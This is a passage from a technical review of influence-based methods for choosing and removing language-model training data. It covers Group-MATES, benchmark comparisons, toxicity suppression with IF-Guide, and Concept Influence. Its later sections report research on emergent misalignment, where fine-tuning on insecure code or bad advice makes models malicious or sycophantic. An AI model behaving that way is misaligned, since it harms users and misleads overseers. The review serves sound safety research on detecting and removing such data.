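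### How Group-MATES models pairs of documents

Unlike random drawing, the redundancy penalties in GREATS and *OPUS* do measure overlap, but only from gradients within each small buffer of candidates. Group-MATES, the method of Yu, Peng and colleagues, instead trains a small network to predict overlap from text, which makes such penalties practical for a whole pretraining corpus. It extends MATES from single documents to pairs:

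1. Probe the current model as in MATES, but train it on two documents in turn instead of one, with 128 examples from FLAN as the reference set. Repeat for 80,000 pairs.
2. Fine-tune an encoder to predict these joint effects. For each document x, it produces an embedding and a predicted separate influence v_x.
3. Use the encoder to find documents with very high or very low predicted influence, pair them with very similar and very dissimilar documents, probe these pairs too, and fit the encoder again.
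4. Use k-means to divide the corpus into 10,000 clusters of documents with similar embeddings.
5. Build the training set one document at a time within each cluster.

Step 3 is there because most random pairs barely interact, so the encoder learns little from them. This step raised the best rank correlation between predicted and measured effects by about 0.2, and a second round added little more.

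The predicted joint influence of documents x and y is

J(x, y) = v_x + α (1 − sim(x, y) / β) v_y

where sim is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and α and β are numbers that start at 1 and change during fitting. At those starting values, two documents with a similarity of 0 simply add up. With a similarity of 1, the second document adds nothing, and with a similarity of −1, it counts double. Yu, Peng and colleagues call these effects cancellation and amplification. One pair that amplified each other consisted of a worked equation that used a greatest common divisor and a text that defined the term. The encoder predicted cancellation well but often missed the strongest amplification.

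To extend the set S, Group-MATES adds the candidate x with the largest sum of J(x, y) over all y already in S. (The paper's formula takes the smallest sum, but this contradicts its definition of influence as a fall in loss.) Dividing by the size of S and dropping the part that is the same for every candidate leaves

v_x − (α / β) × average over y in S of [sim(x, y) v_y]

The rule therefore penalizes redundancy by subtracting more from candidates that resemble influential documents already in the set. Suppose α and β are 1 and the set contains one document with an influence of 2. A candidate with an influence of 1.8 and a similarity of 0.9 scores 1.8 − 1.8 = 0, while one with an influence of 1.2 and a similarity of 0.1 scores 1.2 − 0.2 = 1. Group-MATES chooses the second candidate, even though it is less influential.

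Comparing every pair of documents in a large corpus would take too much computation, so Group-MATES compares documents only within clusters. With 10,000 clusters of equal size, there are 10,000 times fewer pairs. The method ignores interactions between clusters, but these were usually weak. It also builds every group from pairs, so it cannot represent effects that appear only when three or more documents combine.

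### How much comes from modelling groups

Yu, Peng and colleagues tested the method on DCLM, a benchmark for selecting pretraining data. Its web text, DCLM-Baseline, has already been thoroughly cleaned and filtered, which makes further gains harder. They trained models with 412 million and 1.4 billion parameters on about 30 billion tokens each. The table shows average scores over 22 tasks, where 0 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is perfect.

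| Selection from DCLM-Baseline | 412M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.4 | 29.5 |
| Classifier for educational value | 21.8 | 29.3 |
| MATES | 22.3 | 30.3 |
| Quad (scores whole clusters) | 22.4 | 29.3 |
| Group-MATES without similarity in selection | 22.7 | not run |
| Group-MATES | 23.5 | 30.7 |

The paper's headline result is a 10% relative gain over DCLM-Baseline for the smaller model, which scored 23.5 against 21.4, a difference of 2.2 points before rounding. The larger model gained 1.2 points, or 4%.

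Only part of this gain comes from modelling groups. For the smaller model, selecting data with the same encoder but ignoring similarity gave a gain of 1.4 points, so accounting for overlap added 0.8 points, or a little over a third of the total. The smaller model's lead over MATES was larger, at 1.3 points, but it also reflects other improvements to the predictor. Training on pairs may have been one of them, since the new encoder also predicted the influence of single documents better than the MATES predictor did. For the larger model, the lead over MATES was only 0.4 points.

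Nearly 90% of those 0.8 points came from the five symbolic problem-solving tasks, while scores on world knowledge fell slightly. Small models can give erratic results on symbolic tasks. In the DsDm experiments, for example, doubling the compute made a model worse at matching brackets. The benefit of modelling groups at this scale is therefore plausible but uncertain.

Selection added 14% to the compute for training the smaller model and 7% for the larger one, so the gains from Group-MATES might justify its extra compute. A short test suggests that better group selection could achieve more. Over the last 100 steps of training, repeatedly choosing the document with the best measured effect on the current set nearly doubled the gain from selecting documents by their separate scores. That procedure takes far too much compute for a full run, and Group-MATES achieved only part of the improvement.

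The published version, *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining*, reports somewhat lower relative gains of 3.5 to 9.4% over random selection and adds a third setting with a larger model of about 3 billion parameters. It measures influence along sampled stretches of training instead of on isolated pairs. It reports nearly twice the gain of the best methods that score documents separately.

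## Does influence selection beat cheaper methods

Researchers testing their own methods reported most of the gains described so far, including DsDm's twofold compute multiplier and the smaller improvements from MATES, OPUS and Group-MATES. These researchers choose the baselines and benchmarks, and they know best how to tune the method they built. Researchers who compare many methods under the same conditions have found less of an advantage. In their tests, influence selection beats random selection in some settings, but methods that need much less compute often do as well or better.

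### One pipeline for every method

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that puts every method's scores through the same selection rule and training run. Chenyan Xiong co-wrote both DATE-LM and MATES, so the benchmark is not fully independent, but his involvement makes its unfavorable results for MATES more credible.

Jiao and colleagues first trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on FineWeb and saved checkpoints after 10,000 and 30,000 steps, or about 10 and 31 billion tokens. At each checkpoint, every method scored the same pool of one million sequences. They then used Gumbel-top-k selection to draw a tenth of the sequences and trained the model on these for 200 steps while lowering the learning rate. They cite earlier evidence that results from such a short final stage carry over to full training runs.

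The influence methods, gradient similarity and MATES, used LAMBADA as the reference set. The other methods were keyword search, representation similarity (which compares a model's internal vectors for two texts) and an existing classifier that rates web pages for educational value. At the later checkpoint, Jiao and colleagues also selected data by measuring one-step influence directly instead of estimating it with the MATES predictor. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

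| Selection | 10,000 steps | 30,000 steps | Reported compute, random = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.73 | 49.83 | 1 |
| Keyword search | 47.49 | 50.26 | 1 |
| Representation similarity | 47.54 | 50.23 | 4.3 |
| Gradient similarity | 47.56 | 50.26 | 11 |
| MATES | 47.76 | 50.13 | 1.13 |
| Directly measured influence | not reported | 50.36 | much more than 1 |
| Educational classifier | 47.73 | 50.63 | 1.07 |

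Every method beat random selection at both checkpoints. MATES and the classifier tied at 10,000 steps. At 30,000 steps, keyword search matched gradient similarity while needing almost no extra computation, and the classifier led direct measurement by only 0.27 points. Repeating a run with another random seed changed the average score by no more than 0.1 points, so this lead is probably more than training noise. But over half of it comes from OpenBookQA, where the classifier answered six more of the 500 questions correctly.

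Direct measurement also lost to the classifier, so errors in the MATES predictor cannot explain the result. Jiao and colleagues regard direct measurement as an upper bound for selection by approximate influence, but it is more precisely a benchmark for methods that estimate the effect of one training step on this reference set. Using a different reference set, or a method that accounts for overlap between documents, could still give better results.

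The choice of target probably matters more. Four of the seven benchmarks test school science, which suits a classifier trained to find educational text, whereas LAMBADA consists of passages from books. At 30,000 steps, the classifier scored about 0.5 points higher than direct measurement on the four science tests and very slightly lower on the other three. In this experiment, then, selecting text for educational value worked better on these benchmarks than selecting it to lower loss on LAMBADA. Influence scores aimed at school science might have done as well as the classifier.

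### What a 200-step run leaves open

Each result in the table is the best of up to four temperatures, from 0.1 to 2. At very high or very low temperatures, influence selection could do worse than random selection, and the best temperature was higher at 10,000 steps than at 30,000. A developer would have to find the best temperature by experiment. Random selection has no temperature to tune, so reporting the best of several results gives the other methods a slight advantage. If training noise is as small as the repeated runs suggest, this advantage is at most about 0.1 points.

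A larger reason to doubt the gains at 10,000 steps is that most of them come from BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions. Accuracy on BoolQ was 52.0% with random data and between 55.6% and 57.1% with the other methods. Answering "yes" every time would score about 62%, so none of these models had learned much about the task. Excluding BoolQ reduces the average gain over random selection from between 0.8 and 1.0 points to between 0.3 and 0.5 points on the other six benchmarks.

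The 200 steps cover about 0.2 billion tokens, which is 2% of the training at the first checkpoint and less than 1% at the second. A run this short can show which text helps a model at that moment, but not whether MATES gains from updating its scores as the model changes, which is the main reason to use it. It also cannot show whether text the classifier scores highly becomes repetitive over a long run. Jiao and colleagues expect methods that adapt to the model to show larger benefits in full training, but they did not test this.

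The compute figures are also calculated in two ways. Gradient similarity processes ten sequences for every one that the model trains on, which gives the factor of 11. The factor of 1.13 for MATES comes from Yu and colleagues' full-length run, in which each round of probes is used for 10,000 training steps. By the same figures, probing just 20,000 documents would take about 80% as much compute as training for 200 steps. MATES therefore needed substantial extra compute in this experiment, and the factor of 1.13 applies only if its gains last through a full run.

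### The same comparison for fine-tuning

Jiao and colleagues also compared methods for choosing fine-tuning data. They used each method to select the 10,000 examples with the highest scores for one target test from 200,000 examples in Tulu 3, an open instruction collection. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on each selection for two passes, using LoRA adapters.

| Selection | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Average |
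|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, mean of three samples | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| Keyword search | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 60.7 |
| Representation similarity | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 | 62.1 |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 63.0 |
| Gradient similarity | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 60.6 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 61.2 |

Both influence methods scored lower on average than random selection. RDS+ did best, and on MMLU and BBH it beat the best-scoring random sample. This agrees with the larger comparison by Ivison and colleagues. Scoring took close to four hours for the representation methods and nine for the gradient methods, while training took an hour and a half.

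These differences are imprecise because the three random samples differed by up to 1.5 points on a single test, and every other method had only one run. Jiao and colleagues also simplified LESS by using one checkpoint instead of several, to keep conditions similar across methods. They kept the highest-scoring examples without quotas, which Su and colleagues found can lead to selecting mostly one kind of example. The results are therefore stronger evidence against gradient scores used in this simple way than against a carefully tuned version of LESS.

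### A test on programming code

*An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, presented in April 2026, tests whether the MATES approach works for code. The researchers trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of source code and evaluated it on seven programming tasks, such as writing functions in Python, Java and C++, answering data-science questions and writing database queries. The reference set contained problems from the same benchmarks with correct solutions, so it matched the tests far more closely than LAMBADA matches a set of science questions.

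Their first experiment used directly measured influence. They took 20,000 new code samples, 2,000 from each of ten programming languages, and trained the finished model on each one for a single step to see how the reference loss changed. They then continued training with either the better or the worse half of the samples. Over five experiments with five repetitions each, the better half gave higher scores on most tasks, so the influence measurements were informative. But they did not train on a random half for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from good samples helping and how much from bad ones hurting.

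The second experiment tested the full MATES method. It used RoBERTa, a small language model, to predict influence, measured 20,000 samples per round, and selected new data every 20 billion tokens. The final model did not do significantly better than one trained on randomly selected code. The rank correlation between predicted and measured influence never exceeded 0.16, compared with about 0.7 for MATES on web text. Measuring four times as many samples hardly changed the correlation.

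The weak point seems to be the predictor, RoBERTa. Scores measured directly at 80 billion tokens had a correlation of 0.69 with those at 100 billion, so they contained stable information that RoBERTa failed to learn from the text. Scores at 20 billion tokens were less stable, with a correlation of only 0.26 with those at 100 billion.

Conflicts between tasks may have made prediction harder. Code that helped with data-science questions tended to hurt function writing, with correlations from −0.11 to −0.38 between the scores. Matching the programming language didn't resolve this. On average, Python samples helped Python tasks no more than samples in other languages did, but the effects of Python samples varied more in both directions.

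### Cheaper ways to choose text

Several selection methods need neither gradients nor probes. Perplexity filtering runs a small language model over the pool and keeps documents within a chosen range of difficulty. The perplexity correlations method uses existing models and favours text from a website if the models that predict that text well also tend to do well on a benchmark. PreSelect applies a similar idea to individual documents and trains a fast text classifier to imitate the results. The DCLM classifier, which helped produce the DCLM-Baseline collection, recognises text that resembles instructions and clear explanations.

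Most of these methods give a document the same score throughout the model's training. The code study suggests they measure something quite different from influence. Its researchers calculated the perplexity of their 20,000 samples and asked GPT-4o to rate their educational value. Neither measure separated high-influence samples from low-influence ones, and average influence fell slightly as the educational rating rose from 1 to 4.

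According to the study, this suggests that the usual filters may miss the best training data. However, the study included no models trained on the text these filters rate highly. A filter whose ratings differ from one-step influence scores can still produce a better model, as the educational classifier did in Jiao and colleagues' experiment.

A developer can also apply a filter that takes less compute first, then use influence scores to choose among the remaining documents. In the Group-MATES experiments, influence selection still beat random selection from a pool that the DCLM classifier had already filtered. Influence scores may therefore be more useful after such a filter than as a replacement for it.

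Any kind of filtering, including selection by influence, can lose its value when training continues for long enough. Matlin and colleagues point to experiments in which models of up to 7 to 9 billion parameters made repeated passes over a limited pool of text. Unfiltered text eventually gave better results than filtered text, because the filtered set was smaller and the model had begun repeating it.

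### Do the scores find the right examples?

Benchmark results don't show whether a selection method did poorly because its influence estimates were inaccurate or because they were accurate but for the wrong target. Sindlinger and colleagues tested the estimates more directly in November 2026. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus with every sentence that had a particular property removed. They then kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The first model presumably got these questions right because of the removed sentences, so a good influence score should rank those sentences highly.

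The properties were four grammatical patterns and a large set of facts, and the models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. Removing the relevant sentences clearly reduced accuracy on grammar. For example, accuracy on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative context, fell from 86% to 54%. Facts were harder to remove because a model can often guess a fact from related text. Accuracy on facts fell by less than 4 points, which left 52 facts to test in one corpus and 261 in another.

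Influence scores found the removed sentences more often for some properties than for others. When the property was a phrase like "there are few cars", 86% of the ten sentences ranked most influential by the best estimator had it. The figure was at most 51% for "anymore" and for word order in certain questions, and 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, it was 35% in one corpus and 26% in the other. Keyword search found the reflexive pronouns every time but did worse than the best estimator on most other properties.

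These figures come from a favourable setting. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct sentence and on a nearly identical wrong one, whereas selection methods usually measure influence on correct text alone. Ranking by correct text alone worked about as well for facts and for two of the grammatical patterns, but not for "anymore" or the reflexive pronouns.

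Many of the other influential sentences were relevant too. A sentence about a boy who hurt his knee can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the most influential sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. Such indirect evidence can be useful for training, so a low figure in this test does not necessarily mean that the selected data is poor.

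But 22% of these sentences were fragments without a verb, such as a place name followed by a date. Sindlinger and colleagues blame scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a name more weight when little else surrounds it. LESS uses the same kind of scaling to reduce the bias of plain dot products towards short answers, but this may introduce another bias towards short text.

Jiao and colleagues ran a related test on facts, designed to make word matching less useful. They fine-tuned models on false statements, for example with "Google" in place of "Microsoft", and used each method to look for the examples behind the models' false answers. For Pythia-1B, the top 50 results from LESS included 50% of the relevant examples, compared with 38% for representation similarity and 31% for keyword search. For Llama 3.1 8B, gradient similarity and representation similarity both found about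 63%, so gradients were clearly worth their extra computation only in the smaller model.

### Errors in estimates that follow the training run

Some estimators, such as the formula of Wang, Song and colleagues, follow an example's effect through all the later steps of training. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the errors in these estimates by removing an example from one training step, repeating the rest of the run as before, and comparing the actual change in loss with the predicted change.

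The largest error Deng and colleagues could correct came from the optimiser. The usual influence formula assumes plain gradient descent and ignores how an example changes AdamW's running averages, which affect later steps. They derived a version that tracks these averages together with the parameters. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and actual changes for some of their models.

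| Model | Learning rate | Usual formula | AdamW version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Digit classifier | 10⁻⁵ | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction improved the estimates every time, but some were still poor. Most of the remaining error comes from assuming that an example's effect is linear at each step. This error grows with the learning rate and accumulates over training. For examples near the end of a run, the AdamW version ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly. An early document in a pretraining run is followed by many thousands of steps, often at a high learning rate, so its effect on the finished model should be among the hardest to estimate.

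Deng and colleagues used this finding to choose data during training. At each step, their method scores each candidate in a batch by its expected effect on validation loss K steps later and trains on the best. With K = 0, this is close to the GREATS rule without its redundancy penalty. A larger K captures more of an example's later effect but also adds more error. On a small digit classifier, the best K was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

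The experiments tested selection on two models that classify digits and on Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on two instruction datasets. In all four settings, the AdamW version chose better data than the usual formula. Looking ahead by 2 to 10 steps also worked at least as well as using scores from a completed run. More accurate influence estimates therefore led to better selection in these experiments. The experiments compared influence methods with each other, so they don't show whether the improved version would beat a quality classifier.

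### Better attribution does not always mean better selection

*STRIDE* (June 2026) gives opposing evidence. Its method makes small changes to a model's internal activations to imitate training on different subsets, then uses the results to work out how much each example contributed. The paper tests several methods on both attribution and selection, using the same 100,000 FLAN examples.

The researchers measured attribution accuracy by checking how well summed scores predicted the effects of training on different subsets, as Park and colleagues had done for TRAK. They measured selection by choosing 1,000 examples for each of 66 tasks, fine-tuning a new copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B on each selection, and comparing the words in its answers with those in the correct answers. AirRep, one of the competing methods, is an encoder trained to predict influence from text.

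| Method | Attribution accuracy | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Random | not applicable | 42.97 |
| Word matching (TF-IDF) | 0.03 | 49.47 |
| LoGra | 0.13 | 49.94 |
| LESS | 0.16 | 49.51 |
| STRIDE | 0.19 | 49.65 |
| AirRep | 0.21 | 49.66 |

Word matching predicted the effects of training data poorly, yet it achieved 93% of the best method's gain over random selection. LoGra, the least accurate of the influence methods here, had the highest score after selection, though the differences are too small to mean much. The selection problem may have been easy, because examples of the same FLAN task often share their wording and finding 1,000 examples of the right task may have been enough.

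If the scores have a correlation of ρ with documents' true values, the expected gain from selection in Fan and colleagues' bell-curve formula shrinks from c σ to ρ c σ, where σ is now the spread of the true values. If attribution accuracy were a good measure of ρ, STRIDE should have gained more than seven times as much as word matching, but both gained between 6 and 7 points. Attribution accuracy must therefore fail to measure much of what makes a score useful for selection.

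One reason influence scores can lose to a simple classifier is that the goal of selection is usually broader than the reference set. Let ρ be the correlation between a document's score and its effect on the final tests. If the errors at each stage are unrelated, ρ is the correlation between the score and the document's effect on the reference set, multiplied by the correlation between that effect and the effect on the final tests. If the second correlation is 0.3, even a perfect score gives a ρ of only 0.3. A classifier that ignores the model would do better if its ratings had a correlation of 0.4 with documents' effects on the tests. These numbers are invented, but directly measured influence on LAMBADA could lose to a classifier for educational value in the same way.

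Improving the estimator should help most when the reference set closely matches the tests and the candidates are hard to tell apart with simpler methods. Deng and colleagues' experiments came closer to these conditions. In other settings, a developer may gain more from improving the reference set or removing redundant documents.

### Counting the whole cost

A fair comparison has to count all the compute used for selection. Besides running the final scoring pass, the developer may need to train a proxy or warm-up model, compute gradients, try several temperatures and reference sets, and discard selections that fail. Published compute multipliers often omit some of this work. For example, DsDm's twofold multiplier leaves out scoring, and Jiao and colleagues' figures leave out the search over temperatures and reference sets, which took up to eight training runs per method at each checkpoint.

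Comparing a method's compute with that of the final training stage alone can also make the method look worse than it is. In Jiao and colleagues' experiment, gradient similarity used as much extra compute as 2,000 ordinary training steps. This was ten times the compute of the final stage but about a fifth of the compute of the whole run up to 10,000 steps. Training on random data for 20,000 more steps raised average accuracy by 3.1 points. Depending on how quickly progress slows, the first 2,000 of those steps might have added 0.3 to 0.5 points, less than the 0.83 points from gradient similarity.

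By this rough estimate, even an influence method that needs a lot of compute could be worth using for the last small part of training. Using it for all the training data would make the whole run take 11 times as much compute. The classifier achieved a slightly larger gain with less than 1% of the extra compute.

The number of runs also matters because results vary with the random seed. A difference of half a point could be meaningful in Jiao and colleagues' pretraining test, where changing the seed moved the average by at most 0.1, but not in their fine-tuning test. The pretraining comparisons in DATE-LM and the code study used models of about 1 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about what would work best for models hundreds of times larger.

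### Sharing the cost across models

The case for influence selection is stronger if a developer can use the same scores for several models. DsDm's scoring took between four and five times as much compute as training its largest model. If the twofold multiplier holds, each model trained on the selected data saves as much compute as its training takes, so five models of that size would save at least as much compute as the scoring took. Reuse works best when the data pool is fixed and the models are similar. The low correlation between early and late scores in the code study suggests that scores that depend on one stage of training are harder to reuse.

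Matlin and colleagues argue that the lasting product of influence research should be a property that explains why certain documents help. Such a property can guide the choice of new data, while they consider a ranking of documents useful only for the training run it was computed for. This understates how far rankings can carry over, since DsDm used scores from small models to train larger ones. But a ranking doesn't cover documents outside the original pool. A developer could train an ordinary classifier to detect the property, and then score new documents without computing gradients.

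One proposed test of this idea gives every method the same total compute. For example, researchers would compute influence on one set of web text, look for a property that the most useful documents share, and train a classifier to recognise it. They would then use the classifier to choose 10 billion tokens from a separate pool to train a 1-billion-parameter model. They would compare this approach with methods such as perplexity filtering, perplexity correlations and quality classifiers. For each of those methods, the compute that the influence study used could go towards more training data or trying other data mixtures.

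Matlin and colleagues propose setting the rules of the comparison in advance, including at least three training runs per method and a cap, for example eight hours, on the time people may spend inspecting documents. The influence-based classifier would have to beat the best rival on new tasks without lowering accuracy on other tests by more than about half a point. They would count failure on two different target abilities as refuting their position at that scale. They report no experiments of their own.

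Their accounting includes all the work on the first set of text except training the model whose gradients the researchers study. That is reasonable if the developer needed the model anyway. If not, the total could leave out as much compute as it takes to train the final model, because in the example both models may have 1 billion parameters and train on 10 billion tokens.

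## Removing data that causes unwanted behaviour

Influence scores can also identify data to leave out. The developer fills the reference set with examples of a behaviour to avoid, such as toxic text, so a high score now means a training example makes that behaviour more likely. The developer can drop the highest-scoring examples, train the model not to produce them, or rewrite them. Content classifiers are again the main alternative, since they need much less compute and can recognise most harmful text from its wording. Influence scores should have an advantage when data looks harmless but has harmful effects.

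### Why dropping toxic documents did little

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) began *IF-GUIDE* with the simplest version of this idea. They trained Pythia-160M on one billion tokens of web text. Their reference set came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings with continuations, and they kept the continuations that the Detoxify classifier rated as toxic. They used EK-FAC to score every training document for its influence on this set, dropped the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model from scratch.

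Dropping up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half reduced it by 33%, but also made perplexity on ordinary text 21% worse and lowered accuracy on LAMBADA by 13%.

Part of the problem is that a document's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. The training sequences were 2,048 tokens long, and a toxic passage may be only a few words. Suppose three toxic tokens score 10 each, while the other 2,045 have random scores with a standard deviation of 1. The toxic tokens add 30 to the total, but the sum of the random scores has a standard deviation of about 45, so the document is hard to distinguish from a harmless one. If the tokens are scored separately, each toxic token stands out by ten standard deviations. Dropping the whole document would also discard the 2,045 harmless tokens along with the three toxic ones.

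High-scoring documents also contained many punctuation marks and common words such as "the". These tokens help a model predict any text, including toxic text, so they raise a document's score without making the model more toxic.

### How IF-Guide suppresses tokens

Coalson and colleagues' method, IF-Guide, scores tokens instead of documents:

1. Average the loss gradients over toxic reference examples to get g_tox, and over non-toxic ones to get g_safe.
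2. Score each training token t by (g_tox − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(t). The subtraction lowers the scores of tokens that help with all kinds of text.
3. Mark the top 1% of tokens. Rank documents by how many marked tokens they contain and how high those tokens score, because isolated high scores are often spurious.
4. Starting with the top-ranked documents, select the marked tokens and one neighbour on each side, until the selection reaches 2% of all training tokens.
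5. Train a new model with the loss

−Σ log p(other tokens) + λ Σ log p(selected tokens)

The first sum is the ordinary training loss. The second lowers the probability of the selected tokens, with a strength set by λ. If λ is 0, these tokens add nothing to the loss, but they remain in the model's context. Coalson and colleagues set λ to 1.

Toxicity here is the highest Detoxify score, on a scale from 0 to 1, among 25 generated continuations of a test prompt, averaged over all test prompts. The table compares IF-Guide with a filter that substituted clean text for every training example Detoxify rated above 0.25.

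| Model | Ordinary training | Detoxify filter | IF-Guide | Rise in perplexity with IF-Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.557 | 0.339 | 0.101 | 4% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.571 | 0.356 | 0.135 | 5% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.585 | 0.375 | 0.118 | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.584 | 0.371 | 0.127 | 29% |

IF-Guide reduced this measure by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4. But in the two largest models, perplexity rose about as much as, or more than, it had in the small model when half the documents were dropped. Coalson and colleagues attribute this to the small training set. When they instead applied IF-Guide while training existing models further, perplexity rose by at most 0.5% and the toxicity measure still fell by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9.

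Matlin and colleagues argue that document removal failed because it scored whole documents, when the harm comes from particular tokens. Tests on Pythia-410M partly support this. Ignoring the selected tokens (λ = 0) lowered toxicity from 0.57 to 0.30, a better result than the Detoxify filter achieved. Penalising them lowered it to 0.14. Choosing the right tokens therefore accounts for about three-fifths of the reduction, and the penalty accounts for the rest.

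Simply selecting the highest-scoring tokens didn't work in early experiments. Penalising marked tokens without their neighbours left toxicity at 0.44, and including two neighbours on each side left it at 0.48. With λ above 1, models tended to repeat tokens endlessly. The good results depend on a narrow range of settings, which a developer would have to find again for a different behaviour.

The measured reduction also depends on the classifier. Detoxify was used both to choose the reference examples and to score the results. According to a classifier trained to detect subtler toxicity, such as stereotypes, IF-Guide reduced toxicity on the same prompts by a factor of only 2.1 to 2.5. Matlin and colleagues give a range of 4 to 10 for both kinds of toxicity, but the figures support that range only for explicit toxicity.

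Scoring one billion tokens with Llama 3.2 1B takes 145 hours on an H100 graphics processor. Using Pythia-160M and some shortcuts reduces this to 7.5 hours, with similar results. Matlin and colleagues point out that the tests reused token selections on the same web text. It is still unknown whether the approach would work on a new corpus or beat a token classifier at equal compute.

### Telling unsafe text from safe refusals

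IF-Guide subtracts the influence of harmless text because toxic and harmless text have so much in common. Jiao and colleagues found that such overlap causes serious errors when a pool contains safe refusals. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and used other unsafe examples as the reference set for each attribution method. In a harder version, the pool also contained refusals of harmful requests, which developers often include to make models safer.

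The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above everything else. A random ranking would score about 0.01 or less.

| Method | Without safe refusals | With safe refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (safety classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 (safety classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| OpenAI Moderation (safety classifier) | 0.269 | 0.253 |
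| Representation similarity, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| LESS, Pythia-1B | 0.704 | 0.515 |
| EK-FAC, Pythia-1B | 0.571 | 0.313 |

The safety classifiers hardly changed, while the attribution methods got much worse because they ranked many refusals as unsafe. A refusal to explain how to build a weapon has the same request and many of the same words as an unsafe answer. Dropping such refusals could make the model less safe. Representation similarity, which uses no gradients, had the same problem, so the cause is probably the reference set and not the influence formula. Subtracting the influence on safe refusals, as IF-Guide does with harmless text, might help, but none of these methods does this.

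Some classifiers were inaccurate. LESS with Pythia-1B was twice as good as OpenAI Moderation at finding unsafe text, even with refusals in the pool. The test also favours classifiers because it measures whether a method finds text that people have labelled unsafe, not how much each example changes the model.

### Scoring against a trait instead of examples

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tried to reduce the effect of shared wording by replacing the reference loss with a measure of the trait itself. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. Researchers can find a direction v in which these numbers tend to move when the model displays a trait such as malice. If a(x) is the activation on a test prompt x, then v · a(x) measures how strongly the trait is present. The score of a training example z is

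−∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This estimates how much the trait would increase if z had more weight in training. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign.)

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was ordinary data, and the other half was one kind of bad data: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or incorrect maths solutions. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the models, and had another language model rate how "evil" or sycophantic the answers were, from 0 to 100.

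Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions for both traits on all four datasets. The most influential examples had far stronger effects than the rest. Training on all the insecure-code data gave an evil score of about 1, while training on a subset chosen by influence gave a score about ten times as high.

A simpler method, the vector filter, scores each example by v · a(z), without using gradients. It took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, while Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds plus the time to estimate the inverse Hessian. The vector filter worked well on medical advice and opinions, where the training data resembles the behaviour in the tests. It sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes, where methods that use gradients were more reliable. Influence should help in such cases because a wrong sum doesn't look malicious.

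On real data, however, the vector filter did best. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a public collection of conversations in which about 2 to 3% of the text is toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. All these evil scores are very low on a scale of 100, so there was little harmful behaviour for any method to remove.

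### Rewriting examples instead of removing them

Removing the right examples can still fail to stop a behaviour if the remaining data also teaches it. Rosser and Lee reported this problem for several ordinary chatbot habits in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026). They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples ranked highest by EK-FAC, by a language-model judge or by another method, and then retrained the model.

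For most behaviours, removing the examples with the highest influence scores worked no better than removing random ones. Refusing harmful requests was the clear exception. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top-scoring 10% did not make the model use such wording less often. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also produced most of the behaviours other than refusal, so Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them and that almost any chat training brings them out.

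*From Reweighting to Rewriting* tested whether influential examples are more useful when rewritten than when deleted or reweighted. The study used four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and the main behaviour it targeted was declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. For each model, the researchers used EK-FAC to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data from either end of the influence ranking. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers to encourage or discourage the behaviour.

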